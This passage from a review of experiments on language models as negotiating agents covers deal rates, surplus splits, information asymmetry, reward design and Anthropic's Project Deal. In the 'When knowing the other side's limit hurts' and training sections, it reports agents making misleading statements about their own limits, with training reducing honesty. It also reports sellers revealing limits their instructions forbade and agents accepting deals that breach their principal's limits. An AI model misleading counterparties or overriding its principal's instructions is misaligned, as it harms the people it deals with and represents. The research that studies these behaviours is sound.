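| After three | 71 | 72 |

o3's fast concessions mostly offset its high opening price. After three concessions, the two sellers ask almost the same price, but a buyer who accepts after the first would pay considerably more to o3 than to the other seller.

o3 had the highest deal rate in both roles despite such high openings, which Petrowsky and colleagues found drove buyers away when people bargained. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the reverse pattern as a buyer. It conceded fastest, at 67 percent per round, and got the smallest surplus share and the fewest deals. With only five models, we can't tell whether the openings caused these results or whether o3 was also better at everything else.

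### Good sellers or bad buyers?

Sellers took 63 percent of the surplus on average. This may be partly because they name the first price, but the historical prices may also help them. The evaluators set each seller's limit at 60 to 90 percent of the lowest past price. If bicycles like ours have sold for 80 to 160, the seller's limit is between 48 and 72, so the seller profits even at the lowest past price.

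The tournament can't separate these advantages from skill. To see why, suppose that a pair's split depends only on how its buyer and its seller do on average. Buyers averaged 37.1 percent overall and 23.0 percent against o3, a difference of 14.1 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 24.3 percent as a buyer, so it should get 10.2 percent against o3, and it got 11.6. An o3 buyer should get 60.5 percent against DeepSeek-V3 and got 61.8. The predictions are also within a point when o3 or DeepSeek-V3 plays against itself.

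The averages therefore describe the splits well, but only in relative terms. If every buyer and seller became ten points better at bargaining, the gains would cancel out and every price would stay the same. A tournament can rank buyers against each other and sellers against each other, but researchers need an outside opponent, such as a script or a person, to tell whether the models are good sellers or bad buyers.

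Tests in which each model plays only itself are even easier to misread, because a buyer's high share can come from either strong buying or weak selling. Liang and Xu had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate supply contracts. In self-play, buyers got 40 percent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen models. When the companies' best models faced each other, Qwen's kept only 27 percent as a seller, which suggests that the Qwen buyers' high share in self-play came largely from weak selling.

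### More deals than the theorem allows

The models closed about 94 percent of feasible deals. We can compare this result with the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which applies because the ranges of the two parties' limits overlap. For the Craigslist goods, Bergemann and colleagues used a scale on which the lowest historical price was 1 and the highest was 2, then drew sellers' limits uniformly from 0.6 to 0.9 and buyers' limits uniformly from 0.4 to 2.1.

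With these ranges, the theorem's conditions require completed deals to have an average surplus of at least 0.75, half the distance from the lowest possible seller's limit to the highest possible buyer's limit. The average over all feasible deals is only 0.68, so even the best procedure must exclude deals with a surplus below about 0.14 to raise the average to 0.75. These make up 11 percent of feasible deals but only 1 percent of the gains.

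So two self-interested bargainers who knew these ranges could close at most 89 percent of feasible deals, a smaller share than the models closed. The comparison is rough, because the models did not know the ranges and their deal rate includes Amazon goods, whose ranges vary. But it suggests that the models, like some people in laboratory experiments, exaggerate less than a purely self-interested bargainer would.

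### Delay, patience and costly mistakes

In the supply contracts, which set a quantity and a payment, only the buyer knows whether average demand will be 80 or 40 units. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations in all.

The models took longer to agree than the equilibrium predicts. The three companies' best models averaged 3.25 rounds and achieved 98.9 percent of the possible surplus before discounting, while their weakest models averaged 2.75 rounds and achieved 91.0 percent. Liang and Xu suggest that capable models use the extra rounds to search for better contracts. OpenAI's models don't fit this explanation, because its best model took fewer rounds than its weakest, 2.68 against 3.40, and still achieved much more of the surplus. After discounting, the models as a group kept 66 percent, compared with 96 percent in equilibrium.

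Patience had the strongest influence on the split, as in Rubinstein's game. The discount factors in the prompts accounted for 90 percent of the variation in surplus shares that the experiment's design produced. A company could therefore use the discount factor in its agent's prompt as a bargaining tool, much as Schelling's buyer uses the limit given to a delegate. As Liang and Xu point out, this number need not match how much delay actually matters to the company.

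Breaches were much more common in these contract negotiations than in haggling over one price. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 percent for the middle group and none for the best. A bicycle buyer only has to check whether 95 is less than 100, while a buyer of supplies has to estimate how many units it will sell at each possible level of demand, multiply by the retail price and subtract the payment. A model that never breaches a stated price limit may therefore still fail when it has to calculate the limit itself.

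### A comparison with people

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) used a house sale that people had negotiated in an earlier study. The seller's limit was $225,000 and the buyer's was $235,000. Four small OpenAI models each played both sides 100 times.

| Bargainers | Median price | Seller's share at that price |
|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 35% |
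| o4-mini | $226,300 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0% |

The transcripts suggest that the sellers were at fault, because they often disclosed their own limit early even though the instructions forbade it. The prices alone aren't enough to tell which side was at fault.

Shah and colleagues then varied each party's alternatives and time pressure in six scenarios. When the prompts included background information about the house, GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six. GPT-4.1-nano's was between $233,800 and $235,000, even in the scenario with a strong buyer. Under the outside option principle, a weak alternative shouldn't change the price, so some insensitivity to alternatives would be correct. But no theory covered here predicts that a strong buyer would pay its full limit.

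Background information sometimes mattered more than bargaining power. In the strong-buyer scenario, adding details of the house raised o4-mini's median price from $225,000 to $235,000, from the bottom of the zone of possible agreement (ZOPA) to the top.

Shah and colleagues conclude that better models do not negotiate better. Their evidence is weak because they tested only four small models from one company, and there were large differences between stronger and weaker models in the tournament.

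### Failed talks, anchors and retreats

*AgenticPay* (Liu, Gu and Song, 2026) contains 111 tasks, ranging from one buyer and one seller to markets with several of each. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each reached a deal in every task when playing all the parties. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, did so in 51 percent of tasks. In 46 percent of its failures, the two sides' prices came within 5 units of each other but neither side closed the gap, even though most of the goods cost hundreds or thousands of dollars.

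GPT-5.2 scored 81.1 as a seller and 58.5 as a buyer. These scores make the split of the surplus look more even than it was, because any valid deal earns 45 points and the surplus share adds at most 55. The total then shrinks by 1 percent for each round after the first. Working backward from the scores, we estimate that the seller got about 70 percent of the surplus and the buyer about 28 percent. These figures don't add up to 100 because we used the average number of rounds.

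Liu and colleagues suggest that the models' training data may contain more persuasive sales writing than advice for buyers. That could explain the sellers' advantage here and in the tournament, but not why buyers did better in the 2024 experiment by Bianchi and colleagues, where the seller also spoke first.

AgoraBench, a benchmark by Oh and colleagues, gives more direct evidence on openings because it changes the seller's first price. When sellers opened at $520 instead of $550 for a camera, the average final price fell by about $5 to $15 in three comparisons, which is between a sixth and a half of the $30 reduction. Letting the buyer make the first offer lowered the final price further in two comparisons but raised it in the third.

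Some smaller models also took back concessions. In one negotiation, a GPT-4o-mini buyer offered $480, dropped to $475 and then $450, and reached a deal after returning to $480. Oh and colleagues see this as instability rather than strategy. The buyer had already shown that it would pay $480, so the lower bids were unlikely to convince the seller.

### When knowing the other side's limit hurts

*Used Car Salesbots?* tests whether knowing the seller's limit gives a buyer an advantage. Five language models each haggle against a copy of themselves over ten cheap goods, such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller make simultaneous offers, each with a message. The sale price is halfway between the bid and the ask.

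In different versions of the test, both sides know both limits, only the seller does, only the buyer does, or neither does. A party that doesn't know the other's limit knows the range it comes from. Each model played 80 negotiations per version. The table gives the buyer's share of the surplus, with failed talks counted as zero.

| Model | Both know | Only seller knows | Only buyer knows | Neither knows |
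|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 32% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 35% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 37% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 33% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 35% | 40% |

In every model, the side with less information got the better deal. The last two columns show that, when the seller was uninformed, buyers who knew the seller's limit did 6 to 21 percentage points worse than buyers who didn't. In the equivalent comparison, sellers who knew the buyer's limit did 15 to 19 points worse.

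The opening offers explain much of this. If the bicycle buyer knows only that the seller's limit is between 40 and 80, it might open near 40. A buyer who knows that the limit is 60 sees no point in offering less, because the seller would have to refuse. But an offer that the seller must refuse can still affect the final price. If the seller opens at 100 and both sides concede at the same speed, they meet at 70 if the buyer opens at 40 and at 80 if it opens at 60. In the experiment, uninformed agents opened beyond the other side's true limit in 66 to 71 percent of negotiations, compared with 5 to 7 percent when both sides knew both limits.

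Informed agents also conceded more when the other side was uninformed than when both sides were informed. The paper compares this to Schelling's idea that weakness can be a strength, because an agent that doesn't know the other side's reservation price behaves as if committed to a tough position.

These results conflict with models in which an informed bargainer takes most of the surplus, but those models use different rules, such as letting the informed party make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Bargaining with repeated simultaneous offers can have many equilibria, so the experiment doesn't refute a specific prediction. GPT-5 gained a lot from knowing the scripted seller's limit in TERMS-Bench, probably because that seller nearly always ends up accepting a bid just above its limit. A language model that opens with an ambitious offer is harder to push that close to its limit.

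The informed agents also tried to mislead. GPT-5.2 rated their honesty about their own limits from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (complete openness). When only one side was informed, that side's average score was between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true. The uninformed side was mildly trusting but still got the better price. A second model, used as a check, ranked the experiments in almost the same order but classed more statements as lies.

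When the evaluators removed messages from GPT-5.2's negotiations, the uninformed buyer's price advantage fell by about half, but the uninformed seller's hardly changed.

### Training for better bargaining

Two of these projects also trained models to bargain. Bergemann and colleagues used two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. They first trained the models to imitate transcripts of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, bargaining with itself. They then had the models bargain against GPT-4.1 and trained them with reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a higher reward. The table gives results against GPT-4.1.

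| Measure | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer's surplus share per deal | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| 14B seller's feasible deal rate | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| 8B seller's breaches in no-deal cases | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |

Imitation training made the models hold out for better terms. Their surplus shares rose by 15 to 40 points in every comparison, but their deal rates usually fell. Reinforcement learning reversed both effects. It also undid the smaller model's improvement in staying within its price limit as a seller. Against o3-mini, an opponent not used in training, the smaller model's breach rate rose from 0.25 percent after imitation to 6.5 percent.

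Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward. Its main part is the surplus share, which counts as zero both after a breach and after walking away. Accepting a bad offer therefore never earns less than refusing it, so the reward gives the model no incentive to keep refusing.

Another part of the reward checks for monotonic concession. A seller loses points if it accepts less than it has already turned down, or if it makes an offer worse for the buyer than one the buyer has rejected. Neither check requires the seller to stop at its limit, so a seller with a limit of 100 passes both if it comes down steadily from 150 to 60.

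This explains the breaches better than it explains the fall in surplus share. After imitation, the 8B buyer closed 69.8 percent of feasible deals with GPT-4.1 at an average share of 40.8 percent, or about 28 percent per feasible case. After reinforcement learning, its share per deal was 20.4 percent, so its share per feasible case could be no higher than that even if it closed every deal. The buyer therefore got worse on the main part of its own reward, and something else must have contributed, perhaps the parts of the reward that depend on well-formed replies.

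*Used Car Salesbots?* reports stronger gains from training Qwen3-8B. The reward was again the agent's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. Training only the buyer lowered prices by about 45 percent of the surplus (which would be 18 for the bicycle) when the buyer knew the seller's limit. Training only the seller raised prices by 35 or 47 percent of the surplus, depending on the method. With the stronger method, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average.

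This training may have worked better than the first project's because the agent in each of these experiments practised against an untrained copy of the same small model, which was probably easier to exploit than GPT-4.1. When both sides trained together, they closed fewer deals, and their combined gains fell by up to 14 percent of the surplus.

Training also reduced honesty, although honesty was not part of the reward. On the scale from 0 to 4, the trained buyer's honesty score fell by 0.35 and the trained seller's by up to 0.72. Without messages, the trained buyer's effect on the price almost disappeared, so it must have depended on what the buyer wrote. The trained seller still got high prices without messages, but its deal rate fell from 63 to 2.5 percent in one version of the test.

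The drop in honesty scores may partly reflect tougher prices rather than false statements, because the judge read the offers along with the messages. In one example from joint training, the offers had become much more aggressive, while the messages were nearly the same bland pleasantries as before.

### Haggling over real goods

In all the tests above, nobody loses anything from a bad deal. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), by contrast, describes a market in which Claude models traded the real belongings of 69 Anthropic employees. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each person had $100 to spend, and nobody could intervene once trading began. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the owners then exchanged the goods.

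Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, but only one run's deals were real. In two of the other runs, it randomly assigned each person an agent running either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The same item could therefore have a stronger or weaker model selling it in different runs, which makes it easier to attribute price differences to the model. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the average price of $20.05. The comparison covers only completed sales, and Anthropic warns that it may overstate the effect if Opus also chose better opportunities.

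Some participants had asked their agents to bargain hard. Sellers who did this got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices, and the effect was no longer statistically significant once Anthropic controlled for asking price. This result is hard to interpret because a high asking price may reflect a better item but is also one way of bargaining hard. Buyers who asked their agents to bargain hard did not pay less.

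People barely noticed when a weaker model had represented them. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06, on a scale where 4 is perfectly fair. Of the 28 people who were represented once by each model in the mixed runs, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku.

The interviews lasted less than ten minutes, too short to learn everything that affects what a good is worth to its buyer. One agent bought its user the same snowboard he already owned. A second snowboard was probably worth far less to him than the first, but the agent could not ask him.
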